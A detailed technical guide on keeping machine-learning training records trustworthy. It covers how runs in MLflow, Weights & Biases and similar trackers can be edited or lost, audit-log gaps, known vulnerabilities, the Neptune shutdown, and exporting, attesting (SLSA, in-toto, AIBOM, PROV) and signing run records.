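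In Weights & Biases, the person deleting a run chooses whether to delete its artifacts too. Weights & Biases' *Delete runs* warns that deleted artifacts, including those linked to the registry, cannot be recovered, even by restoring the run. But Weights & Biases' *Dedicated Cloud*, the page for customers with their own isolated installation, says that support staff can restore artifacts for seven days by default. A team should plan as if deleted artifacts cannot be recovered.

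Weights & Biases does not let anyone reuse the identifier of a deleted run, so nobody can delete a run and log a doctored one at the same address. The identifiers are not sequential, however, so a missing run does not leave an obvious gap.

Artifacts can also disappear without anyone choosing to delete them. A Weights & Biases artifact may have a time-to-live, after which the service deletes it. If a team administrator sets a default, artifacts without their own policy inherit it. A default meant to clear out old intermediate checkpoints could therefore delete a checkpoint that an auditor needs.

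### People who run the database

MLflow's server software blocks changes to a logged parameter, but the underlying database does not. Someone with the database password can change the value with one SQL command, and MLflow will display the new value as if the training script had logged it. The Stack Overflow thread on deletion includes SQL commands that remove whole runs with their metrics and tags. The database may keep a log of changes for a while, but its administrator usually controls that log too.

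ML Metadata has the same weakness. TensorFlow's reference shows that a program can connect directly to the database instead of going through a metadata server. If the store uses SQLite, the entire record is a single file that anyone with write access can alter.

A hosted service better protects records from direct changes to the database. A customer of Weights & Biases' shared cloud cannot reach the database and can make only the changes the service permits. A customer who installs the same product on its own machines can reach the database, so an auditor should ask who operates the server before relying on any of the rules in this table. "Edit" and "manage" are MLflow permission levels that apply only if the team has turned on authentication.

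| Entry | Change possible after the run | Who can make it | Trace in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow parameter | Add a new one | Users with edit permission | None |
| MLflow metric | Add values | Users with edit permission | Old values remain |
| MLflow tag, including the commit | Replace or delete | Users with edit permission | None |
| MLflow name, status, end time | Replace | Users with edit permission | None |
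| MLflow run | Delete or restore | Users with manage permission | Marked as deleted until purged |
| MLflow deleted run | Purge | Whoever operates the server | None |
| W&B config, summary, name, tags, notes | Replace | Users who can edit the run | Audit-log entry, on some plans |
| W&B artifact manifest | None | Nobody | Not applicable |
| W&B artifact description, metadata, aliases | Replace | Users who can edit the artifact | At most, a last-update time |
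| W&B run or artifact | Delete | Users with deletion rights | Audit-log entry, on some plans |
| ML Metadata artifact, execution or context | Replace properties | Any program that can write to the store | Last-update time |
| ML Metadata event | None through the library | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Any entry in a database the team runs | Any | Database administrator | None |

### Access controls

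By default, an MLflow server requires no login, so anyone who can reach it over the network can read, edit and delete its runs. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* describes an optional login system with separate permissions for reading, editing and managing. When it is on, users can read everything by default but need further permission to change anything.

These permissions separate deletion from editing, but a single edit permission covers both logging new runs and changing old ones. A training script needs it to create a run and log metrics, and can also use it to replace or delete tags on earlier runs in the experiment.

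Whoever creates an experiment automatically gets manage permission for it. In many teams that person is the engineer who trains the model, and they can then delete unfavorable runs and decide who else has access. Administrators can do anything, including restarting the server with authentication turned off.

MLflow also creates the first administrator account with a published default password. MLflow advises users to change the password promptly, but its login page does not limit attempts. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) classifies the built-in password as a vulnerability because an attacker can use it to act as the administrator.

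Turning on the login system has not always protected the whole server. In MLflow versions up to 3.9.0, some functions still accepted requests from people who had not logged in, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*. OSV's *MLFlow allows Tracing + Assessments Access* (2026) describes another flaw, which let any logged-in user read traces, and attach assessments to them, in experiments that user had no permission to access. This second flaw matters less for training runs because traces mostly concern AI applications.

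### Audit logs

An audit log lists who did what in a system, and when. It can reveal an edit that left no mark on the run itself. Open-source MLflow has no audit log. A team can put another server in front of it and log the requests, but such logs usually omit the contents of a request, so they would show that someone set a tag but not the tag's value.

Weights & Biases has a built-in audit log of user activity (*Track user activity with audit logs*). The log is available on dedicated and self-managed installations, but on the shared cloud only customers with an Enterprise plan can use it. Self-managed installations copy the log to the customer's storage every ten minutes.

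The log's published list of fields includes none for a run's identifier, the setting that changed or its old value. If someone lowered the learning rate in the fine-tuning run's config, the log could show that a particular user had updated a run in that project, with the time and the user's network address. If the project had 40 runs, an auditor would know that the user had edited one of them but not which.

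Other changes may not appear in the audit log, because its list of recorded actions covers creating, reading and deleting an artifact, but not editing its metadata or moving an alias. On the shared cloud, Weights & Biases does not collect audit logs for open or public projects, so a team that makes its project public for outsiders to inspect has no audit log of later changes.

Weights & Biases does not promise to keep audit logs for any particular period, and it advises customers who need them long term to copy them regularly to long-term storage. A single request on the shared cloud returns at most seven days of entries, so a team should schedule the export at least weekly. It should also check the dates of the entries it receives, because the same saved request could fetch a different week after an upgrade. In one version of the instructions, `startDate` is the newest day in the range,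 while in the September 2026 text for dedicated and self-managed installations it is the oldest.

When the log goes to the customer's own storage, whoever administers that storage can edit or delete it. For health data covered by the US privacy law HIPAA, Weights & Biases tells customers to keep the logs for at least six years in a place where nobody inside or outside the organization can change them. A team that expects a dispute over its model could reasonably adopt the same rule.

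#### Three months of missing entries

An audit log can also fail without anyone noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large internal service into smaller ones and omitted a setting that one of them needed to publish audit events for OpenAI's API platform. The service kept working, but its audit events were lost. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in events. It learned of the problem from customers and opened an incident on February 19, 2026. Engineers deployed a fix a little over two hours later.

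The gap affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of API keys, projects and users. OpenAI rebuilt some entries from other databases, but it could not recover who had performed each action or from which network address. For six types of event, it could reconstruct only the latest update to each item, so any earlier updates were lost.

The same failure could affect a log of training runs, though this log was not one. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that nobody made a change. A team can test its log by renaming a dummy run every week and checking that an entry appears. A similar check would have exposed OpenAI's gap in days instead of months.

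### Break-ins

In August 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in MLflow to steal cloud credentials, the keys that programs use to reach cloud storage and other services. The flaw, CVE-2026-64849, let an attacker make the MLflow server send web requests and return the responses. The server sits inside the team's network, so it can reach addresses that an outsider can't, including the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials.

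CVE Program's *MLflow* (2026), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists all versions before 3.15.0 as affected. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, gives a narrower range that starts at version 3.3.0. It adds that attackers could exploit the flaw without a password only on servers with authentication off. Both sources list 3.15.0 as the fixed version, so teams on any earlier version should upgrade.

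The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the MLflow flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on August 19, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026). CISA gave the federal systems it covers until September 2 to deal with it, according to The DropTimes' *Actively Exploited MLflow Flaw Can Expose Cloud Credentials*. Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (2026) reported that attackers were taking credentials and other secrets. Version 3.15.0 also fixed a separate flaw that let a logged-in user read other people's artifact files without permission, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-64849*.

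The public record rates the flaw's direct effect on confidentiality as high and its effect on integrity as low, because the flaw mainly lets attackers read data. Attackers can do more damage if they steal credentials. An MLflow server often holds the credentials for both the database with the run's entries and the storage with its files, because users reach both through the server. An intruder with those credentials can bypass MLflow and its permissions.

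Such an intruder could replace both the fine-tuning run's checkpoint and the digest logged for it, so that the two still match. Depending on the installation, stealing the cloud credentials may be enough to do this. The database may have a separate password, so that the credentials open only the storage, but they may also open the vault where the team keeps that password.

The advisories describe stolen credentials, not altered training records. Upgrading does not invalidate stolen credentials, so a team that ran an exposed server should replace every credential the server could use. The team should then compare its runs and files with copies that those credentials could not have changed.

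### The end of Neptune

A record can also be lost because the company that stores it closes the service. On December 3, 2025, the tracker company Neptune announced that OpenAI had agreed to acquire it and that it would shut down its hosted service. It closed new sign-ups, stopped automatic renewals and told customers to export their data before 10 a.m. Pacific time on March 5, 2026, after which it would irreversibly delete whatever remained (Neptune, 2025).

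Neptune offered an export tool and published guides for moving to other trackers, but some of this help came late. On February 11, about three weeks before the deadline, it documented how to export the model registry from version 2 of its product. The guide for one of the other trackers appeared on February 17.

The service shut down at 12:00 UTC on March 6, 18 hours later than planned. According to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, the company permanently deleted all hosted projects, runs, parameters, metrics, logs, artifacts and reports. Customers could no longer upload runs they had saved locally while offline. Neptune's *FAQ* rules out any recovery or temporary access. Neptune had also said it would not transfer customer content to OpenAI, so the buyer should not have a copy either.

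Customers who ran Neptune on their own machines kept their data. Their installations continue to work while the license is valid, but Neptune planned to withdraw the software images and end support on March 8. A customer who had not saved the images would struggle to rebuild a broken server, even with an intact database.

For a model trained with Neptune's hosted service, the exported copy may now be the only tracker record, and it is weaker evidence than the original page. Before the shutdown, an auditor could compare a team's copy with the one on Neptune's server, which the team could edit only through the service. Now the team holds the only copy and can change it freely. If the team loads the export into another tracker, the new page may also show the import date instead of the training date.

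#### Addresses that stop working

Links to records can break even if the service that hosts them keeps running. Papers and model cards often cite a Weights & Biases run by its web address, which is the company's domain followed by the team, the project and the run's identifier. A notice in Weights & Biases' documentation says that the domain "will change on September 30" for all the company's websites and services. The notice does not specify the year, the new domain or whether old links will redirect.

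The change affects only the first part of each address, so an author should cite the team, project and run identifier separately to let a reader find the run under the new domain. Because the project can also be renamed, a paper that depends on a run should include an exported copy with its digest, which does not rely on any address.

### Keeping a copy

The best time to export a run is as soon as it ends, before anyone has a reason to edit it. The export is usually small. Twenty metrics logged at each of 4,000 steps make 80,000 numbers, which take up a few megabytes, while a checkpoint can take up 14 gigabytes.

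In Weights & Biases, the obvious method, `history()`, returns a sample of 500 points by default, so it would omit seven eighths of the fine-tuning run's curve. `scan_history()` reads every row, but if the user names several metrics, it returns only the rows that contain all of them. If the script logged the training loss at every step and the validation loss every 500 steps, asking for both would return just eight rows. The following script avoids both problems:

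```
import json, os, wandb

os.makedirs("export", exist_ok=True)
run = wandb.Api().run("team/project/run_id")
run.download_history_exports("export/history")
for name in ("config", "metadata", "summary_metrics"):
    with open(f"export/{name}.json", "w") as f:
        json.dump(getattr(run, name), f, default=str)
for file in run.files():
    file.download(root="export/files")
```

By default, `download_history_exports` raises an error if part of the history is not ready, so the team can try again later instead of saving an incomplete copy. The team should also save the manifests of the run's input and output artifacts. It can find those artifacts with `used_artifacts()` and `logged_artifacts()`.

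An MLflow run's summary contains only one value per metric, so users should request each metric's full history. A team that runs its own server should also back up the database and the artifact storage together, because the database doesn't contain the checkpoints, and the files alone may not show which run produced them.

A second export a few months later is an easy way to detect edits. The two copies should have the same config, parameters and metrics, and someone should be able to explain any difference. The team can make a SHA-256 manifest of the first export with the commands given earlier, then either sign the manifest or send its digest to someone outside the team.

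The team should decide how long people will rely on the model and keep the record at least that long. In Weights & Biases, setting an artifact's time-to-live to `None` exempts it from the team's default expiry. On a dedicated or self-managed installation, the administrator can also lengthen the period before the service permanently removes deleted runs. Raising `GORILLA_DATA_RETENTION_PERIOD` to 336 hours, for example, gives the team 14 days to notice a mistaken deletion. That setting does not apply to artifacts, so they need a separate backup.

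The team should keep the copy in storage that prevents changes for a fixed period. Amazon S3's Object Lock, in its strictest mode, stops even the account's owner from deleting or overwriting a protected version before the period ends. The team should test the settings with a dummy file first, because mistakes in this mode are hard to undo.

The person who trains the model should not control every copy of the record. In MLflow, someone outside the training team can create the experiment and give the training job only edit permission, so the engineers can log runs but not delete them. The job's cloud account should be able to add files to the backup but not remove or replace them. A third person should administer the backup, using credentials that neither the training job nor the MLflow server ever holds.

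## Translating a run record into a standard attestation

An exported run keeps the format of the tracker it came from. A customer who checks models from ten suppliers might need separate software for MLflow parameters, Weights & Biases configs and ML Metadata events, and would still have to work out which checkpoint each record describes. In-toto statements avoid both problems because they all have the same outer structure and identify their files by digest. But trackers collect some information that has no obvious place in the standard formats, and often don't record facts that a useful attestation needs.

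### The parts of a statement

An in-toto statement lists its files under `subject`, the kind of claim under `predicateType` and the claim itself under `predicate`. A verifier compares digests to decide whether a statement applies to a file. The subject may include digests from several algorithms, and according to in-toto, the file matches if any one of them matches. A dishonest team could therefore build two checkpoints with the same MD5 digest and present either one as the file the statement describes, even if the statement also lists a SHA-256 digest. The team and the verifier have to agree on which algorithms they accept. The team should list only SHA-256, and the verifier should refuse to match on anything weaker.

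The predicate can describe almost anything. The in-toto maintainers have vetted a set of predicate types for common uses, and they offer help with uses the set doesn't cover. SLSA's provenance format is the usual choice for recording how a file was made. In its terms, the training run is a "build" and the cluster is the "build platform." The format has two parts.

The first part, `buildDefinition`, covers the inputs. Its `buildType` identifies a template for running this kind of build and reading its parameters. The `externalParameters` are values the platform's user chose. SLSA requires recipients to check them, because a user could choose anything. The `internalParameters` are optional values set by the platform, and a recipient who trusts the platform doesn't need to check them. The `resolvedDependencies` are the files the build fetched, ideally with their digests.

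The second part, `runDetails`, covers this particular execution. The `builder` field identifies the platform, which includes the software, hardware and people that a recipient has to trust for the attestation to be accurate. The `metadata` field holds an identifier for the execution and its start and end times. The `byproducts` field lists other files, such as logs, that might help someone investigate a problem later.

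SLSA's rules make it hard to state that a list of dependencies is complete. Readers must treat an empty field the same as a missing one, so a team can't use an empty list to declare that a run used no other data. Even at SLSA's highest build level, platforms only have to make their best effort to list every dependency.

### Fitting a run into the fields

| Tracker item | SLSA field | Fit |
|---|---|---|
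| Checkpoint | `subject` | Good, with a SHA-256 digest |
| Commit and uncommitted changes | `resolvedDependencies` | Good |
| Dataset and starting weights | `resolvedDependencies` | Good, with strong digests |
| Packages | `resolvedDependencies`, as a container image or package list | Good |
| Settings passed to the script | `externalParameters` | Good |
| Settings left at their defaults | `byproducts`, in a file | Indirect |
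| Run identifier, start and end times | `metadata` | Good for a single execution |
| Random seed | `externalParameters`, if the user passed it | Partial |
| GPU type and layout | `internalParameters` or `externalParameters` | Partial |
| Metric curves | `byproducts`, in a file | Digest only |
| Restarts | None | Requires several statements |
| Choice of one checkpoint over others | None | Requires another kind of statement |

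SLSA's parameters should contain the values that the user passed to the platform. If a command-line option halves the batch size, the halved value belongs in the statement even if the configuration file still has the old one. A weight decay that the script never specifies won't appear, so the statement has the same gap as MLflow's autologging. To fill this gap, SLSA suggests listing the digest of the fully evaluated configuration among the byproducts. The training script can write that file at startup, after combining the defaults, the configuration file and the command-line options.

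SLSA also advises platforms to limit the number of parameters by moving settings into input files. This makes automated checks easier, because checking the commit also checks every setting stored in it. But an outside auditor without access to the repository would see only a commit hash where a tracker would have shown the learning rate.

SLSA has no field for random seeds. A seed that the user passed to the script fits among the external parameters, and the build type's documentation would have to state which of the program's random number generators the seed controls. If the script picked its own seed when it started, the value belongs in the configuration file listed as a byproduct.

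**Hardware.** GitLab's *Class*, a reference page for the company's provenance code, lists the machine's architecture and the type of executor as internal parameters. A training platform could list its GPUs there too. If the engineer chose how to divide the work among the eight GPUs, that layout is an external parameter instead. Internal parameters are optional, so a statement can follow the specification without mentioning a GPU.

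**Metric curves.** The 80,000 numbers in the fine-tuning run's curves could go directly into the statement, but a separate file, listed as a byproduct, is more practical. SLSA reserves byproducts for files that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce, and a training curve is both. The statement then contains only the file's digest, so if the team loses the file, the statement can't be used to recover the curves.

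A provenance statement has one execution identifier, one start time and one end time. If a job crashes at step 1,900 and resumes from the checkpoint saved at step 1,500, a single statement running from the first start to the final end would not show the crash, so the team should write two. The first has the step 1,500 checkpoint as its subject, and the second lists that checkpoint as a dependency. The checkpoint's digest has to cover the optimizer's saved state as well as the weights, since the second job started from both.

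Adding a custom "restarted" field is a poor alternative. SLSA allows extra fields, but readers must ignore any they don't recognize, and ignoring one should not turn a rejection into an acceptance. A warning that might lead someone to reject the model therefore doesn't belong in such a field.

**The choice of a checkpoint.** The fine-tuning script saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so the team had eight to choose from, and perhaps more from earlier runs. The provenance of the released checkpoint would look the same if the team had picked it from 40 attempts. SLSA has a separate format, the verification summary, in which a verifier states whether a file passed a named policy. A team could use this format to record that the checkpoint met a safety threshold, but not which candidates the team rejected. To record those, the team would need its own predicate listing each candidate's digest and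 test results.

#### What the tracker doesn't supply

`builder` is the hardest field to fill from a tracker. A hosted tracker can identify the account that logged a run, because the script has to present that account's key. It can't verify which machine did the training or whether the logged code was the code that ran, because the script reports both. A team can copy the cluster's name into the field, but the name is still self-reported. It becomes stronger evidence only if the platform that runs the training writes and signs the statement.

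Many of the tracker's digests, such as MLflow's 8-character values and ETags, are also too weak to copy into a statement. The team should instead use SHA-256 manifests made before training.

SLSA accepts a Git commit hash as a digest, but most repositories still use SHA-1, for which researchers published a collision in 2017. Git now detects the known attack, so the hash is adequate for most purposes. A team that expects a hostile reader can also list a SHA-256 digest of a source code archive as a separate dependency.

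### The fine-tuning run as a statement

Here is a statement for the fine-tuning run, assuming it finished without a restart. Words in capitals stand for identifiers that would normally be web addresses, and the digests are invented and shortened.

```
{
  "_type": "IN_TOTO_STATEMENT_V1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "checkpoint-4000.safetensors",
     "digest": {"sha256": "5b1e..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA_PROVENANCE_V1",
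  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "TEAM_FINE_TUNING_V1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "script": "train.py",
        "steps": "4000",
        "tokensPerStep": "524288",
        "peakLearningRate": "0.0003",
        "seed": "42"
      },
      "internalParameters": {
        "gpuType": "H100",
        "gpuCount": "8"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "code", "digest": {"gitCommit": "c07d..."}},
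        {"name": "diff.patch", "digest": {"sha256": "e91a..."}},
        {"name": "container image", "digest": {"sha256": "30f6..."}},
        {"name": "train.sha256", "digest": {"sha256": "a4d2..."}},
        {"name": "starting weights", "digest": {"sha256": "77bc..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "TEAM_CLUSTER"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "RUN_ID",
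        "startedOn": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-10-05T16:54:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        {"name": "full-config.json", "digest": {"sha256": "1c88..."}},
        {"name": "metrics.json", "digest": {"sha256": "d05f..."}}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is the checkpoint file itself rather than a manifest, so a customer who has only the checkpoint can compute its digest and find the matching statement directly. For the dataset, the statement gives the digest of the manifest `train.sha256`, which lists every file.

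An auditor can repeat the earlier compute estimate from these lines. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 4,000 steps of 524,288 tokens should take eight H100s about 7.7 hours, and the job lasted 7.9 hours. The match shows that the statement is consistent, but a team that wrote every line itself could easily make the numbers agree.

`peakLearningRate` has a defined meaning only because the team's build type gives it one. Another team might write `lr` and mean the average rate. SLSA recommends that verifiers reject external parameters they don't recognize, so a customer's software would probably reject the second team's statement until someone configured it to accept the new name. A build type shared by many teams would fix this, and it would make suppliers easier to compare than any new field would.

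### Several parents and no fixed output

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the existing formats, in-toto and SLSA, are unsuitable for AI because they "model single-parent, deterministic transformations." An AI model often has several parents. A distilled model is trained to imitate a larger one, so it depends on both the larger model and the data used in that training. A merged model combines the weights of two or more checkpoints.

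The first half of the claim is wrong about the formats. The statement above lists five dependencies, including a dataset and the starting weights, and a merged model's statement could list all its source checkpoints in the same way. Ordinary software also needs to list many dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus themselves measured 48 open-source projects that together declare 4,664 direct dependencies, an average of about 97 each.

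SLSA doesn't require builds to be deterministic either. Its specification says that others can rebuild an artifact "if desired," and version 0.2 of the format had a flag for whether a build was reproducible, so it allowed for builds that weren't. Version 1.0 dropped the flag and leaves reproducibility to be inferred from the builder's identity. A training platform can therefore issue valid provenance for a step that nobody can repeat exactly.

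The objection is stronger when it concerns what the list of parents means. SLSA's dependencies are unordered and have no standard roles. A program can determine that a distilled model depended on two checkpoints, but not which was the teacher, unless the build type defines names for them. The list also doesn't preserve the order of the data, which can affect a model's weights. If one statement covers all eight checkpoints from the fine-tuning run, it links each of them to the whole dataset, although the checkpoint from step 500 had been trained on only an eighth of the tokens. A separate statement for each checkpoint, or a file that records the data order, would be more accurate.

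Cesarano and Monperrus also want policy decisions in the lineage graph, and a verification summary covers only some of these. Their most persuasive point is about cooperation between organizations. No convention settles what each company in a chain should attest, and companies have commercial and legal reasons to say little about their data. A fine-tuning team can list the digest of its starting weights, but a recipient can't trace the lineage further if the company that trained those weights has published nothing. Under SLSA, an artifact's level doesn't extend to its dependencies, so a recipient has to judge each parent separately.

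LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, shows why such a chain would be useful. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. As Cesarano and Monperrus recount, no software connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them automatically. If every model had come with provenance, a search for the dataset's digest would have found many of them. But LAION-5B was published as a list of links, so teams that downloaded the images at different times had different files. Their statements would have needed both the digest of the original list and a manifest of the downloaded copy.

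#### Deterministic steps need a full record too

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the deterministic parts of a pipeline by digest, including quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested how well this works for GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. They tried to recreate the published files of four model repositories from the information on the repositories' pages.

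For the most common 4-bit format, that information alone was not enough to reproduce any of the files. Liu and Tsai then supplied two missing details. One was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The other, needed for some of the models, was the precision chosen for each group of weights. With both, they recreated seven of eight files bit for bit on x86 processors and five of eight on ARM.

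Comparing digests can therefore verify quantization, but only if the record is unusually complete. If the platform chose the compiler setting, it would probably be an internal parameter in a SLSA statement. Internal parameters are optional, so a quantizer could follow the specification and still omit a setting that others need to repeat the work. Omitting calibration data, which some quantizers use to decide where precision matters most, can cause the same problem. Liu and Tsai could not recompute the calibration file in their test, so they recommend publishing it and recording its digest. None of the specifications they examined requires this.

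### What published models come with

The statement above shows what a team could publish. Most published models come with much less documentation, and what exists serves different purposes.

A model signature identifies the released files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format in which one signature covers a list of files and their digests. The format's section for custom annotations isn't supported yet. The package *model-signing 1.1.1* writes the list as an in-toto statement with its own predicate type. A customer can use the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the weights, but the signature doesn't cover the dataset, learning rate or code version unless the publisher ships files that contain them. NVIDIA signs a similar list for its model catalog, according to Liu and Tsai.

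Liu and Tsai also examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded the full environment used to quantize the model, and only 19 repository pages named the release of the quantization software. For 148 repositories, an outsider could at least obtain the original weights and any calibration file. Liu and Tsai point out that GGUF has no field for the environment, so the result partly reflects the format rather than the publishers' habits.

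An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, such as its datasets, software and parent models. It extends the component lists that software companies already provide, usually in the CycloneDX or SPDX format. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, to collect whatever each model's page and files disclosed.

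The average AIBOM scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, but this overstates the documents' quality. Twenty of the points are for basic fields, such as the format's version number, that the tool always fills in, and no model scored below 46. Almost every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 of these were meaningful.

Datasets appeared in 39 percent of the AIBOMs and hyperparameters in 25 percent. The field for information about training was empty for all of the almost 98,000 models. Many Hugging Face pages do describe training, which suggests that the tool never fills that field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's methods may affect which fields appear. The figures for datasets and hyperparameters are more informative, because the tool can evidently find both. Datasets were named for 65 percent of the models whose pages cited a paper and 35 percent of the rest.

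A dataset's name isn't enough to identify it. The example AIBOM in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes a model that predicts cancer risk. The AIBOM gives the model's SHA-256 digest but records the training data only as a line of text with a name, a version and an identifier. It also lists a batch size and a GPU. These describe how the model runs after training, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for training settings.

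AIBOMs can contain much more if software writes them during training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that records the input files, number of passes through the data, batch size, container image, metrics and logs. The platform computes SHA-256 digests of these files and links them through a signed in-toto record. Writing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Large files would take longer to hash, but this would still be a tiny share of an eight-hour job. The prototype accepts only approved training workflows and doesn't yet link one model's AIBOM to its parent's.

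| Item | Tracker run | Model signature | AIBOMs measured by Erfan and colleagues | AIBoMGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | If the script logs it | Only if shipped with the model | Named in 39% | SHA-256 digest |
| Training settings | Usually, without some defaults | No | Hyperparameters in 25% | Yes |
| Code | Usually a commit | No | Link to a repository in 59% | Approved workflow and container image |
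| Metric curves | Yes | No | No | Metrics and logs, with digests |
| Released model | Often a weak digest or none | Digest of every file | Name and version | SHA-256 digest |

On this evidence, trackers usually record more about training than the attestations and inventories that accompany published models. This is because of how people use the attestation and inventory formats, which could hold more. SLSA's parameters accept any JSON data, so a team could copy an entire config into them, and AIBoMGen shows that a signed record can include metrics and logs. The comparison is also uneven, because a tracker's page is often private, while the signatures and AIBOMs describe what publishers were willing to disclose. However, even a bare model signature identifies the released files better than most tracker runs do.

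### Exporting to W3C PROV

Researchers who want to share training records often use PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) vocabulary that predates both SLSA and the modern trackers. PROV describes entities (such as files), activities (such as training runs), and agents (such as people or programs). If a run "used" a dataset and a checkpoint "wasGeneratedBy" the run, a program can follow the two links from the checkpoint back to the dataset, much as in ML Metadata.

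PROV handles two cases well that are awkward in SLSA. It can record a restarted job as two activities, the second of which used a checkpoint that the first generated. It can also record the choice of a checkpoint as an activity that used the test results of all eight candidates and was carried out by a named engineer. But PROV doesn't require digests, distinguish a user's settings from the platform's, or include a signature.

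According to Padovani and colleagues, MLflow2PROV converts existing MLflow experiments into PROV graphs and adds information from the project's Git repository. A team can use it on old runs without retraining anything. But it can't recover information the team never logged, such as a missing dataset, or strengthen a weak digest, and it copies any false values already in the run.

yProv4ML records PROV data while the script runs. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *yProv4ML*, describe functions that closely resemble MLflow's, so an engineer has to change little code. The library can log parameters, metrics, files, energy use and the structure of the model, and it automatically saves environment variables and the required software packages. The team has used it on more than 500 GPUs at once. Each process writes its own file, and a further PROV document can link them, so someone who receives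 only one of the files may be looking at a single GPU's share of the run.

The published measurements of yProv4ML's overhead cover storage, not training speed. Long series of numbers take up a lot of space when written as text, and one provenance file reached 39.8 megabytes. Moving the metrics into Zarr or NetCDF, two formats for large arrays of numbers, reduced the total to 2.7 megabytes with Zarr and 2.4 with NetCDF, a saving of more than 93 percent. With compression, the saving fell to about 75 percent, because the original shrank to 8.7 megabytes, compared with 2.1 for Zarr and 2.3 for NetCDF. When the metrics are stored separately, the PROV file only points to them, so the team has to record the metrics file's digest to keep the two together.

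An export can also reverse the direction of a link. Newer versions of yProv4ML treat a logged item as an output unless the script marks it as an input. If the engineer forgets to mark the dataset, the graph shows the fine-tuning run producing its own training data. A program that traces the checkpoint back to its inputs would miss the dataset, even though the file is in the record. After each export, someone should check that the dataset and the starting weights appear as inputs and the checkpoint as an output.

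A team can use both formats by saving the PROV graph as a file and listing its SHA-256 digest among the byproducts of the SLSA statement. The statement then ties the detailed history to the exact checkpoint.

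## Signing a run so that later changes show

A signature on a run's record is useful only if a verifier can later reproduce exactly the bytes the team signed. This is harder for a run than for a file, because the tracker spreads a run over many database entries, and two programs can write the same entries as different bytes. Before signing, the team has to decide which entries to freeze and how to write them.

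Trackers generally leave signing to their users. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) noted in *Atlas* that tools such as Weights & Biases, Neptune and Kubeflow Pipelines typically provide only unauthenticated metadata, so nothing cryptographic ties an entry to whoever wrote it. MLflow doesn't appear to sign runs either, although an outside developer has written a plugin that does.

### The procedure

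The team should freeze everything that nobody has a good reason to change after training. In MLflow, that includes the run's identifier, start time, commit, parameters, and the full series of every metric. The team should leave out the run's name, notes, and ordinary tags, because people routinely edit these and each edit would cause a false alarm. Files don't need separate entries if the team has logged the digests of its SHA-256 manifests as parameters, as recommended earlier.

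Next, the team needs a canonical form, a single fixed way of writing a record as bytes. JSON, the text format that most trackers use to exchange records, allows fields in any order, optional spaces and several ways of writing a number. Python writes a learning rate of 0.00001 as `1e-05`, while a web browser writes `0.00001`, so the same value produces unrelated digests. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a canonical form that sorts fields by name, removes the spaces between them and writes every number as JavaScript would.

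Training records can easily run into this format's limits. A run that diverges often logs its loss as NaN ("not a number"), which the format rejects with an error. The format also can't represent every integer above about 9 quadrillion, so a script should write a 64-bit random seed as text. The format doesn't reorder lists, so the script has to sort each metric's values.

This script, `freeze.py`, writes the canonical record of an MLflow run:

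```
import sys, jcs
from mlflow import MlflowClient

run_id = sys.argv[1]
client = MlflowClient()
run = client.get_run(run_id)
metrics = {
    name: sorted([m.step, m.timestamp, repr(m.value)]
                 for m in client.get_metric_history(run_id, name))
    for name in run.data.metrics
}
sys.stdout.buffer.write(jcs.canonicalize({
    "format": "frozen-run-v1",
    "run_id": run_id,
    "start_time": run.info.start_time,
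    "commit": run.data.tags.get("mlflow.source.git.commit"),
    "params": run.data.params,
    "metrics": metrics,
}))
```

It saves metric values as text, which avoids the problem with NaN. It also reads everything back from the server instead of using the training program's variables, so any rounding by the database affects the signed copy and later copies equally.

Cosign, the command-line tool of the open-source signing project Sigstore, can hash and sign the result:

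```
python freeze.py RUN_ID > run.json
cosign sign-blob --bundle run.sigstore.json run.json
```

The signature also needs a time from someone other than the signer, because signers can set their own clocks to any date. A timestamp authority provides one by signing a digest together with the current time. Sigstore's *Timestamps* recommends timestamping the signature instead of the file, because this shows when the team signed. Sigstore's public log used to supply the time, but its operators could have changed that time without detection. The log's second version leaves timestamps to a separate authority.

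A timestamp shows only that the signature existed by a certain moment. If the fine-tuning run ended on Monday and the timestamp is from Thursday, the team had three days to edit the record before signing it. The job should therefore start the signing script as soon as training ends.

The team should store `run.json`, the signature bundle and the script outside the tracker, in storage that prevents changes. With only a digest, a verifier could tell that something had changed but not what. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announces the log's second version, gives another reason to keep the files. The log doesn't store attestations, and users are expected to save the proof it returns when they upload an entry.

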